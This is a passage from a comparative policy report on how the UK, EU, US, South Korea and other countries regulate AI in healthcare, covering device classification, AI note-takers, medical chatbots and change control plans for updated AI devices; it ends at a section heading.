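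The proposal was not close to becoming law on 6 October. In July, the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) reported that Oliver Schenk, who leads the work for Parliament's public health committee, had published a draft report and that member states were still examining the text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. The committee settled its position in early December, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacy journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the original proposal, but Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text.

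The outcome will matter in Northern Ireland, where changes to EU device law normally apply. The UK government therefore sent Parliament its *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* on the proposal. If the EU followed the German doctors' advice and wrote the AI duties into device law, those duties would probably apply in Northern Ireland even without the AI Act, possibly before the UK government had introduced any of its own.

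### The United States has a strong regulator but no healthcare AI law

The FDA has more direct power over devices than the MHRA does. Since Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1976, the FDA itself has decided whether most higher-risk devices may go on sale. This is roughly the power Tallon told the House of Lords committee he would like. By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices contained more than 1,200 products.

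Very little of the US statute is about AI. In 2016 Congress excluded some kinds of health software from the definition of a device. In December 2022 it allowed the FDA to authorise plans for future changes to a device, which suits AI well but applies to devices of every kind.

The FDA can also write binding rules for a single type of product. When it authorises the first device of a new type, it may set "special controls" that later devices of that type must meet. In 2018 it authorised software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. The regulation that followed defines such products by their use of an "adaptive algorithm". It requires clinical performance data, user training, and a protocol for how much the device can change before its safety might be affected. The United States has therefore had binding rules for one type of diagnostic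 AI since 2018, though they cover only a tiny part of the field.

The FDA sets out most of what it expects from AI developers in guidance. It published final guidance on change plans for AI devices in December 2024, and a month later a draft on how to document and manage an AI device throughout its life. These documents are marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and a company may satisfy the law in some other way. In practice, few companies will want to do so, because the FDA also decides on their applications. American guidance therefore probably has more force than British guidance on the same subject would, since private approved bodies make most of the decisions in Britain.

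In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians and on general wellness products, leaving more of both free from active regulation. In February, by contrast, a binding regulation on manufacturers' quality systems took effect, bringing American requirements close to the international standard that European manufacturers already use. It applies to medical devices generally, including pacemakers, and not just to AI.

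Outside device law, several federal agencies have rules on particular uses of AI. Since May 2025, hospitals that take federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination by the decision tools they use. In 2025, another federal rule began requiring vendors of certified patient record software to disclose how its predictive tools were developed, although the health department proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025. Some states have also passed laws. But Congress has not passed an overall law on AI in healthcare, and nobody is required to coordinate the existing rules. The American system covers many of the same issues as the British recommendations, and much of it is binding, but it is hard to describe as one set of comprehensive rules.

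### South Korea

South Korea has the strongest claim to have had comprehensive rules for AI in healthcare before the UK. Its Digital Medical Products Act is a separate statute for digital products, and AI was one of the main reasons for it. The Act entered into force on 24 January 2025 (Baade and Noh, 2025, *South Korea’s Digital Medical Products Act Now Enforced*), eight months before the UK set up the National Commission and more than 20 months before the government accepted the Commission's recommendations.

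When a bill for the Act appeared in 2023, Asia Business Daily's *The First Step Toward Institutionalizing Digital Health* reported the complaint that Korean law was "structured only for existing hardware-based medical devices", which made it hard to develop new products and manage them throughout their lives. The National Commission said much the same about British law three years later. Korea's National Assembly passed the Act in January 2024.

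The Act regulates the manufacture and import of digital medical devices (including diagnostic AI), combinations of a drug with a digital product, and what it calls digital medical and health support devices. The last group covers products such as wearables and apps that help people look after their health but do not qualify as medical devices. Britain's 2002 Regulations do not cover these support devices.

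Companies need permits from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS), the Korean regulator, for both their business and their products, as Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025) explains. In slides for an international meeting of device regulators, the MFDS (2025) set out what the new system would change:

- criteria for classifying AI products according to the digital technology they use
- wider acceptance of health data as evidence, including data from everyday care
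- a way to make planned changes to a product after approval
- cybersecurity management over the product's whole life
- quality system requirements specific to software and AI

This list overlaps heavily with the British recommendations, but South Korea already has legislation behind it and has filled in much of the detail. MDREX's *Administrative Notice on the Enforcement Rules for the Digital Medical Products Act* describes eight sets of regulations that the ministry put forward in December 2024. They differ from ordinary device law on matters such as classification, approval and manufacturing checks. An Enforcement Decree took effect on the same day as the Act. JNM Global's *Establishment of the Enforcement Rule of the Digital Medical Products Act* (2025) dates the Enforcement Rule, which includes specific criteria for classifying products, to 28 February 2025.

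The government phased the Act in. Esser (2026), in *Summary of Revised Regulations on Classification and Designation of Digital Medical Products*, describes a revision of the classification rules in January 2026. A second phase of the Act began at the same time and brought in the provisions on health support devices. The whole Act was therefore in operation by October 2026.

The Korean Act covers digital products in general, and AI is only part of its subject. This is one of three possible objections to counting South Korea as first. But the Act has specific rules on AI, so it would be odd to credit the UK for a narrower title.

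A better objection is that much of the Korean system is guidance. According to the MFDS slides, there are 32 guidance documents under the Act. One of them, published in January 2025, covers how to review and approve devices that use generative AI. Chu (2025), in *South Korea issues world’s first generative AI medical device guideline*, reported that the ministry described it as the first in the world. But this guidance explains an Act rather than replacing one. A company that ignores it must still get a permit under a law that has specific provisions for digital products.

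The most serious objection is that the Act covers those who make and import products, but does much less to regulate the hospitals that use them. MLex's *South Korea issues more guidelines on AI-applied medical products* reports that the ministry issued guidelines on the development, distribution and use of AI devices, as the Act requires, but these are only guidelines. The National Commission's recommendations go further on hospitals, at least on paper, by including proposals on readiness, contracts and redress.

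South Korea's second law, the AI Basic Act, partly fills this gap. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers AI in every sector. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* includes health and medical uses among its examples of high-impact AI. The Act's definition includes medical devices, digital medical devices and AI used in the wider provision of healthcare.

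In South Korea, a business that provides high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as is technically possible, protect users, arrange for human oversight and keep records of these measures. The EU's list of duties for high-risk systems is similar, but South Korea's duties started two and a half years before the EU's will apply to medical devices. A company that already takes equivalent measures under another law does not have to repeat them, which should help manufacturers that comply with the Digital Medical Products Act.

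The AI Basic Act was binding law on 6 October 2026, but companies faced little penalty for breaking it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a hospital that only uses a diagnostic tool it has bought may have no duties under it.

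Together, the two Acts covered more AI in healthcare with binding law than anything the UK had in October 2026, and they came into force earlier. At least the product rules have real consequences, since a company cannot lawfully sell a digital medical device without complying with them. The Acts are not fully comprehensive, because they leave many of the duties of hospitals and clinicians to guidance or general medical law, but the British recommendations that would fill the same gap are not law either.

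### Japan, China, Singapore, Canada and Australia

Japan has regulated standalone medical software as a device since November 2014, under its Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act. An amendment that took effect in 2020 lets manufacturers agree on later changes with the regulator in advance. Neither measure is limited to AI, but in 2018 the health ministry issued a notice specifically on AI, explaining that a doctor who uses a diagnostic program remains responsible for the final decision. Japan also passed a general AI law in 2025, which mainly promotes research and use. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy under the law, but face no penalties if they don't.

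China has a binding State Council regulation on medical devices, whose current version took effect in June 2021. Its device regulator issued guidance on classifying medical AI software that July, and the regulator's review centre issued detailed guidance in March 2022 on what an application for an AI device should contain. Since 2022, China has also had binding rules on how healthcare providers use AI, though they cover only online consultations. These rules bar AI software from replacing doctors and bar online clinics from generating prescriptions automatically.

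If guidance counts, Singapore may have the best case of all. Its Health Products Act gives the regulator binding powers over devices, as in other countries. In October 2021, the health ministry, the device regulator and the public health system's technology agency also published *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines*, which set out good practice for developers and for the hospitals and clinics that use AI. The guidelines are short and voluntary, but they came five years before the British government accepted a plan to produce something similar.

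Canada has no AI-specific law, but its Medical Devices Regulations of 1998 are binding and cover software. The government's bill for a general AI law died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A month later, Health Canada published guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a device that uses machine learning.

Australia has gone further in adapting its device law. In February 2021 it amended the regulations under its Therapeutic Goods Act to deal with medical software, adding new classification rules and excluding some low-risk products. These changes are binding, but they apply to software whether or not it uses AI. The government had considered compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI across the economy, but in December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

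### Where each country stood on 6 October 2026

The UK appears twice in the table below, once for its law and once for the MHRA's policy paper. In the fourth column, "yes" means the instrument already imposed legal duties on that date. An instrument covers "use" if it addresses the hospitals, clinicians or other organisations that use AI, whether or not it also addresses the companies that sell it.

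| Country | Instrument | Date and status | Binding? | Healthcare or general? | Products or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | in force since 2002 | yes | healthcare, not specific to AI | products |
| UK | acceptance of the 44 recommendations | published 6 October 2026 | no | AI in healthcare | both, as plans |
| EU | Medical Device Regulation | applied since May 2021 | yes | healthcare, not specific to AI | mainly products |
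| EU | AI Act, high-risk duties | adopted 2024, due to apply to devices from August 2028 | not yet | general | both |
| EU | reform of device law | proposed December 2025 | no | healthcare, with a change to the AI Act | mainly products |
| Italy | Law 132 of 2025 | in force since October 2025 | yes | general, with provisions on health | use |
| US | device provisions of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | in force since 1976 | yes | healthcare, mostly not specific to AI | products |
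| US | FDA guidance on change plans for AI devices | final since December 2024 | no | AI in healthcare | products |
| US | federal rule on discrimination by decision tools | applied since May 2025 | yes | healthcare, includes AI | use |
| South Korea | Digital Medical Products Act | in force since January 2025, second phase January 2026 | yes | healthcare, with AI-specific rules | mainly products |
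| South Korea | AI Basic Act | in force since January 2026 | yes, but no fines in the first year | general, with health as "high-impact" | products and services |
| Japan | Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act | covers software since November 2014 | yes | healthcare, not specific to AI | mainly products |
| Japan | AI promotion law | in force since 2025 | yes, but no penalties | general | mainly government policy |
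| China | State Council regulation on devices | current version in force since June 2021 | yes | healthcare, not specific to AI | mainly products |
| China | review guidance for AI devices | issued March 2022 | no | AI in healthcare | products |
| China | rules on online consultations | issued 2022 | yes | healthcare, with provisions on AI | use |
| Singapore | Health Products Act | passed 2007, device rules from 2010 | yes | healthcare, not specific to AI | products |
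| Singapore | AI in Healthcare Guidelines | issued October 2021 | no | AI in healthcare | both |
| Canada | Medical Devices Regulations | in force since 1998 | yes | healthcare, not specific to AI | products |
| Canada | guidance on machine learning devices | issued February 2025 | no | AI in healthcare | products |
| Australia | Therapeutic Goods Act and device regulations | software changes in force since February 2021 | yes | healthcare, not specific to AI | products |

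## Which AI tools count as medical devices, and how strictly are they checked?

British, European and American rules first determine whether an AI tool is a medical device and, if it is, which risk class it belongs to. Both decisions depend mainly on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so one program can fall outside device law while another with the same code needs an independent assessment.

### Why so much British software is in the lowest class

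The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 take their risk classes from an annex to the 1993 European directive, which long predates diagnostic apps. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) identifies the two rules in that annex that matter most for this kind of software. Rule 10 puts software that allows "direct diagnosis" in Class IIa. Software that monitors vital signs goes in Class IIb if a sudden change could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts everything else in Class I.

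Class I is therefore the default. A manufacturer that thinks its software does not directly diagnose patients can place it in Class I and declare that it meets the law. The company must still compile a file of evidence and register the product with the MHRA, but registration does not mean the MHRA has approved it. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before a hospital starts using the software.

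The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" broadly, to include software that makes a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for one. It also includes software whose maker claims that it supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks. If a program estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, and doctors are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment, the MHRA thinks it belongs in Class IIa. When the user is a member of the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough.

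If every manufacturer followed this interpretation, a lot of diagnostic AI would already need an approved body's certificate. But it is only guidance, and manufacturers, who are the first to apply it, have a reason to prefer a reading that avoids an outside assessment. Babylon, a British company that collapsed in 2023, registered its symptom checker as a Class I device, even though patients used it to find out what might be wrong with them.

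When a company self-declares, most of the evidence stays in its files unless the MHRA asks for it. This helps explain why the National Commission, according to HTN, found only a limited understanding of the risks and benefits of Class I AI products. The finding doesn't show that these products are harming people, and some may be very good.

Problems with software are also hard to notice, as the trade association ABHI explained when it complained that companies can hardly see enforcement. A surgeon can remove a broken hip implant and send it back, but misleading software does harm indirectly, when a doctor trusts it too much. Finding the pattern often requires studying the software's performance across many patients.

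The National Commission wants a new definition of a device to make it clearer when device law covers AI products. It also wants a new classification system that takes account of clinical risk and the whole life of the device, and that deals with the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I. Some products might then need more than self-registration before use, while low-risk products would still face only light checks. The consultation planned for 2027 will have to turn these aims into specific classes.

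The UK's legal definition of a medical device, which the MHRA quotes in its guidance, covers the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment and alleviation of disease. It doesn't include "prediction" or "prognosis", which are in the EU's 2017 definition, but the MHRA adds both when it explains its examples. Hospitals already use AI to predict which patients will deteriorate. Such a tool probably counts as a device because it also monitors patients or helps to prevent illness, but the definition should be clearer so that manufacturers don't have to work this out for themselves.

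### Software that takes notes

The MHRA published its guidance on ambient voice technology on 29 July 2026, six weeks before the National Commission reported. It contains nine worked examples, and in five of them the product is not a medical device:

- a transcript of a consultation
- a summary of a consultation
- structured data for records such as medication lists
- suggested clinical codes that match terms the doctor or patient actually used
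- a draft letter or discharge summary

In all five, a clinician reviews what the software produces, and the software is not supposed to add any clinical judgment of its own.

The other four products are devices. One drafts reports and suggests diagnoses based on the patient's test results. Another saves its notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. A third offers "generated insights" that can include diagnoses, along with a warning that they are not meant to replace traditional methods. The MHRA does not accept that the warning exempts the product from device law, because the maker promotes the feature in its sales material.

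The last of the four is a medical device only because of how it is marketed. It does exactly what the plain summariser does, but its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". If the manufacturer removed that claim from its website and all its other material, the same software would no longer be a medical device.

The guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that whether device law covers a tool could depend more on its marketing than on what it does for doctors and patients.

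The guidance also departed from NHS England's earlier advice. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals that tools which use generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as devices, and asked for at least Class I status. Some companies, including TORTUS, had already accepted this. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes TORTUS's note-taker, which is based on a large language model, as self-declared in Class I. A rival that offers only summaries can now stay outside device law.

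The strongest argument for the MHRA's position is that the doctor was present and can correct the summary, for example by adding chest pain that the patient mentioned but the software left out. But a busy doctor is more likely to miss the omission, and the next doctor, who has only the note, can't spot it. Summarising also involves choosing what matters, even when the software has no diagnostic feature.

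Language models can also invent things. The MHRA calls hallucination a "well-known behaviour" of generative AI and expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through product design before resorting to warnings. But device law doesn't require this of companies that make plain summarisers, because those products are not medical devices.

There is not yet much evidence on how often any of this hurts patients. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that it had recently begun investigating the use of these tools in hospitals. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said of these tools that the technology is accelerating but the implications for patient safety are "not fully understood". The MHRA decided which tools count as medical devices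 before that investigation had reported.

### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU's definition of a device also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, but its classification rules are much stricter on software. The Medical Device Regulation has a rule written specifically for software, Rule 11, which works as follows:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa.
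- It moves up to Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It moves up to Class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or Class IIb if it follows vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

The British rules classify diagnostic software mainly by whether it provides the diagnosis. The EU's Rule 11 also covers software whose information people use to make a decision, so very little diagnostic software can stay in Class I. A company that sells only in Great Britain may therefore be able to self-declare a product that would need a notified body's certificate in France.

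For now, the difference is smaller in practice than on paper. Under certain conditions, manufacturers who self-declared their software under the old directive can keep selling many of those products in the EU until the end of 2028 without a certificate under the new rules.

Rule 11 is also hard to apply. Almost any wrong diagnosis could kill someone in unlucky circumstances, so a literal reading would put most diagnostic software in Class III, alongside heart valves. In their guidance, EU regulators avoid this by also considering how much the decision depends on the software and how ill the patient is. For example, Class III includes software that analyses brain images to guide treatment for acute stroke, while Class IIa includes a program that ranks chemotherapy options for a specialist to choose from.

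The device reform that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would rewrite Rule 11 so that the class depends more on the seriousness of the patient's condition, and more software would qualify for Class I. A device that needs no outside assessment generally doesn't count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, so software moved to Class I could avoid both that assessment and the Act's checks on high-risk systems.

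If both reforms go ahead, the UK will move software out of its lowest class and the EU will move some back into its own, so the two systems might end up quite similar. But the EU has had its stricter rule since 2021. The UK consulted on new classification rules for software that year and still has not replaced its existing ones.

### The American exemption

In the United States, Congress decided in 2016 that some software which helps clinicians make decisions is not a device at all. To qualify for this exemption, the software has to meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

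1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

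The condition on images and signals keeps a large part of medical AI under FDA control, whatever else the software does. Software that measures a nodule on a scan is a device, but software that drafts a report from the radiologist's written findings may not be. The distinction can be subtle. For blood sugar, the FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

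The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient or family member remains a device. In Britain, the MHRA similarly sets a lower threshold for what counts as "direct diagnosis" when the user is a lay person. The reason in both countries is presumably that a doctor is more likely to notice a bad suggestion.

It is less clear what a doctor needs in order to review the basis for an AI recommendation. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data it relied on and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. A developer can supply all of this without being able to explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, so it is debatable whether a doctor who has read it can "independently review"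 that answer.

The FDA revised this guidance on January 6 and 29, 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), many critics of the previous version, from 2022, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. These critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee.

The main change concerns software that makes only one recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device because it thought doctors need a list of options to exercise judgment. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will not enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past treatment. The FDA will still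 enforce the law if the program also analyses spectroscopy data to identify the infection.

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the new position "a bit confusing", because the FDA still maintains that software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the condition on recommendations. This creates an odd category of products that are legally devices but that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. Software that meets all four conditions has a more secure exemption because it is written into the statute, whereas the FDA could end its leniency towards the antibiotic program by publishing another document.

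The FDA also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the condition on recommendations. The National Law Review lists this among the biggest edits, and notes that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a formal petition. But the change probably frees very few products from regulation. The FDA still says software for urgent decisions fails the condition on review, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. For example, it will leave alone a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Covington concludes that the FDA has kept its overall approach, which seems right.

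In the US, the FDA puts software that counts as a medical device into one of three classes. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer has to show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices usually need full approval with clinical evidence. Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* reports that the vast majority of AI devices are in Class II, and that some of the experts Stanford HAI brought together wanted finer categories. Because most AI devices share one class, a hospital can't learn much about the risk of any one product from its class.

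### Three products under three sets of rules

The table below applies these rules to three imaginary products. The note-taker writes summaries for a clinician to check, and its maker claims nothing more. The X-ray software looks for signs of a collapsed lung and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The chatbot's maker advertises it to the public as a way to find out what illness they might have. The answers are best estimates, and a regulator with the full details could disagree. The EU rows also apply to Northern Ireland.

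| Product | Where | A device? | Class | Who checks it before sale? | What is uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | Great Britain | no | none | nobody under device law | very little, unless the maker adds medical claims or features |
| Note-taker | EU | probably not | none, or probably IIa if it is a device | nobody, or a notified body | whether summarising with AI goes beyond storing and communicating information |
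| Note-taker | US | probably not | none | nobody under device law | whether any of its features amount to clinical advice |
| X-ray software | Great Britain | yes | probably IIa | an approved body | whether the maker could argue that sorting a queue is not "direct diagnosis" and self-declare in Class I |
| X-ray software | EU | yes | IIb or III | a notified body | how likely a missed case is to cause death or permanent harm |
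| X-ray software | US | yes | II | the FDA | very little, since the FDA has had a category for such software since 2018 |
| Patient chatbot | Great Britain | yes | probably IIa | an approved body | whether its suggestions amount to an indicative diagnosis |
| Patient chatbot | EU | yes | IIa, IIb or III | a notified body | which illnesses it covers and how serious a mistake would be |
| Patient chatbot | US | yes | probably II | the FDA, or nobody | whether the FDA would treat it as a simple symptom checker, which it generally leaves alone |

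Mostly the same products count as medical devices in the EU, the United States and Great Britain. The rules differ more on which risk class a device falls into, and the X-ray software is the clearest example. It needs a serious outside assessment in the EU and the United States, but in Great Britain a manufacturer could try to avoid one. The version a British hospital buys may well have a CE mark, though, which would mean a European notified body had checked it under the stricter EU rule.

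The American row for the chatbot may be the most surprising, because the FDA has long had a policy of not enforcing device law against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor. The FDA had simple questionnaires in mind. A chatbot that discusses a patient's whole medical history does much more, but the boundary between the two is not obvious.

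### Chatbots whose makers disclaim medical use

The imaginary chatbot was an easy case because its maker openly advertised it for diagnosis. Far more people use chatbots that are not openly advertised for that purpose. The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025) for the National Commission cites a survey estimating that just under one in ten people get health and care information most often from chatbots.

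All three systems leave most of this use outside device law because a general-purpose chatbot has no stated medical purpose. Its skill at medicine doesn't affect this. In its guidance on note-takers, the MHRA says that including a particular technology in a product doesn't determine the product's purpose, and that misuse or unexpected outputs don't automatically give it a new one. By this logic, a chatbot could answer any number of questions about chest pain without becoming a device.

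The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker claims or implies a medical use elsewhere, including on websites and in sales presentations. It also tells manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. A maker that trains its chatbot to take a medical history and then publicises how well it does so might struggle to rely on a disclaimer.

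ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how close a product can come to being a medical device. Users could connect their medical records and ask for help understanding test results. OpenAI said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and at first did not offer it in the UK or the European Economic Area. Under the MHRA's approach, that disclaimer would be only one piece of evidence about what the service is for, and how OpenAI promoted the service would matter at least as much.

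American regulators also look beyond the label. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from how the company promotes it. But under a rule the FDA revised in 2021, it will not conclude that a company intends a new use merely because the company knows that health professionals use its device that way. A company can therefore know that doctors are using its product in an unapproved way without becoming responsible for that use, provided it doesn't encourage them.

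The National Commission's recommendations may not change much here. In its call for evidence, the MHRA wrote that a future framework should also consider AI tools that are not devices, but HTN reports that the recommendation on the definition is meant to clarify when AI products are devices. A clearer definition could simply confirm that general-purpose chatbots are not medical devices. The framework would then cover the X-ray software thoroughly but include very little about the AI that the public uses most.

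### Should the rules follow actual use?

The RCP's complaint about note-takers applies to chatbots too. Two tools that do the same thing in practice can cause the same harm, whatever their makers say they are for. Because the rules depend on stated purpose, a company can also avoid the cost of an assessment by promising less, even if it expects customers to use the product in the same way as a regulated one.

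Language models make the problem worse. Unlike a thermometer's label, the label on a product built on a language model describes only a small part of what the software can do. The MHRA notes that manufacturers can quickly extend such products to more complex uses. It tells them to reconsider whether device law applies each time they change the product, but that again leaves the decision to the manufacturer.

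On the other hand, a manufacturer can only test a product for a specified purpose. An approved body can check whether software finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but not whether a chatbot is safe for everything a doctor might ask it. Manufacturers also need to know which rules apply before they sell a product, when its actual use is still unknown.

A rule based purely on use would cover far too much, because doctors consult search engines and textbooks and do calculations in spreadsheets. The MHRA gives the example of software that reproduces a medical textbook on a screen. A doctor may well use it to make a diagnosis, but having an approved body certify it would bring little benefit. Companies already find the system cumbersome. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, highlights complaints in the National Commission's evidence about "existing duplication and fragmented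 oversight".

These objections apply much more strongly to checks before sale than to oversight afterwards. A regulator could decide how to treat a new product based on its stated purpose, then reopen the decision if many people were using it for diagnosis and the manufacturer knew. The manufacturer would then have to restrict that use or get the product assessed for it. The MHRA has begun to explore the issue. In the AI Airlock exercise that included TORTUS, participants examined how a tool's functions, links to other systems and real-world use can change its scope and risk class.

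To do this well, the MHRA would need to know how people use products that don't yet count as devices. Device law doesn't require anyone to collect that information, because the duties to monitor a product after sale begin only once it counts as a device. An AI note-taking tool that doctors have come to rely on for diagnosis could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

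## How may an AI device change after it is approved?

An approved body or a regulator assesses one version of a device. The maker of a hip implant may sell that version for a decade, but an AI tool's maker usually has a newer version ready within months and then has to work out whether the original approval covers it.

Most AI devices on sale are "locked", meaning that they change only when the manufacturer releases an update. An update may retrain the model on more data, adapt it to a new scanner or correct an error. Other devices can retrain themselves while in use. As Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) explains, retraining raises safety concerns because small changes to the data or the model may have dramatic effects.

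But preventing updates can also hurt patients. Suppose a company discovers that its skin cancer detector misses melanomas on dark skin. It retrains the model in a month, then waits six months for a new assessment while hospitals keep using the flawed version. Even a tool that isn't updated can become less accurate, because hospitals replace their equipment and see different patients over time.

Device regulators have traditionally required a new assessment only if a change is significant. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and goes ahead. This works for an implant, since an engineer can usually predict what a new coating will do, but the effects of retraining a neural network are much harder to predict. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a meeting in February 2026 at which regulators, clinicians and companies tried out a draft flowchart for identifying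 significant changes. They concluded that they couldn't judge a change's significance from its technical details alone, because so much depends on how people use the tool. For example, moving a decimal point on a screen is trivial for a programmer but could mislead a nurse. These were the participants' views, not MHRA policy.

### The American change plan

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to the device and the tests that each must pass. The regulator assesses this plan together with the device, and later updates that follow the plan need no new application.

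In the United States, a manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which removes this requirement for changes that are consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it.

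The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes in enough detail for someone to test them. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, but "retrain on images from two more cameras" might be acceptable. The manufacturer also states whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
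2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks.
3. The *impact assessment* compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and considers what the changes might do in combination.

A plan can't cover a change that would give the device a new intended use. The FDA also recommends keeping the number of planned changes small, so that it can review each one properly. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan, but can fix it or make an ordinary application. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

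Congress also required a competitor that claims substantial equivalence to compare its device only with the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, not with one that the manufacturer later updated under a plan. Otherwise a series of updates that the FDA never examined could become the standard for new products.

Manufacturers have been slow to use these plans. The FDA had probably authorised fewer than a hundred by the end of 2025, when its list of AI devices had well over 1,200 entries. A company has to design tests for updates it may never make, and many presumably don't know what they will want to change in two years.

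### A retraining plan in numbers

A hypothetical tool examines photographs of moles on adults and flags possible skin cancer. Two measures describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with cancer whom it flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. A tool that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Because a company can raise one measure by lowering the other, a plan needs a pass mark for both.

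Suppose the plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model if sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity is at least 85%. The manufacturer tests a new version on 1,000 adults, 200 of whom have cancer. The tool flags 184 of those 200, a sensitivity of 92%, and clears 696 of the other 800, a specificity of 87%. The update passes, so the manufacturer can release it without a new review.

Suppose the manufacturer also wants to offer the tool for children. It needs a new review even if the tool scores 99% on both measures, because the regulator approved the tool on evidence about adults. Melanoma is very rare in children, and an unnecessary biopsy may require a general anaesthetic, so the balance of benefit and risk is different and the old pass marks may be wrong. People at the MHRA workshop disagreed about some extensions to new groups of patients, but agreed that extending a tool from adults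 to children would probably be a significant change.

Besides the two percentages, the plan needs to specify whether the measured sensitivity or the bottom of its margin of error must reach 90%. With 200 cancers in the test, a measured sensitivity of 92% is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 88% to 96%. If the plan requires the bottom of that range to reach 90%, the update fails. To pass with the same score, the manufacturer would need to test the tool on about 700 people with cancer.

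A tool with a good average can also perform much worse for some patients. Suppose that 160 of the 200 people with cancer have lighter skin and 40 have darker skin. The tool could flag 152 of the first group (95%) and only 32 of the second (80%), and still flag 92% overall. DeepX AI, which makes a real tool for assessing suspicious moles in pharmacies, brought this problem to the workshop, where participants worried about the shortage of British training images of darker skin. DeepX wanted a plan that would set out in advance how it could close such gaps as data became available. Participants supported the idea in principle, provided that performance stayed within agreed limits, but had doubts about using synthetic images to make up the shortage because these can amplify bias.

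Small losses can also accumulate. If the original version had a sensitivity of 96%, and successive updates scored 94%, 92% and 90%, each would pass, but the last would miss ten cancers in every hundred instead of four. A manufacturer could prevent this by promising that no version will do worse than the original. The workshop's participants agreed strongly that plans should deal with cumulative change, but they didn't settle how much change should trigger a new assessment.

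### Two tests in the EU

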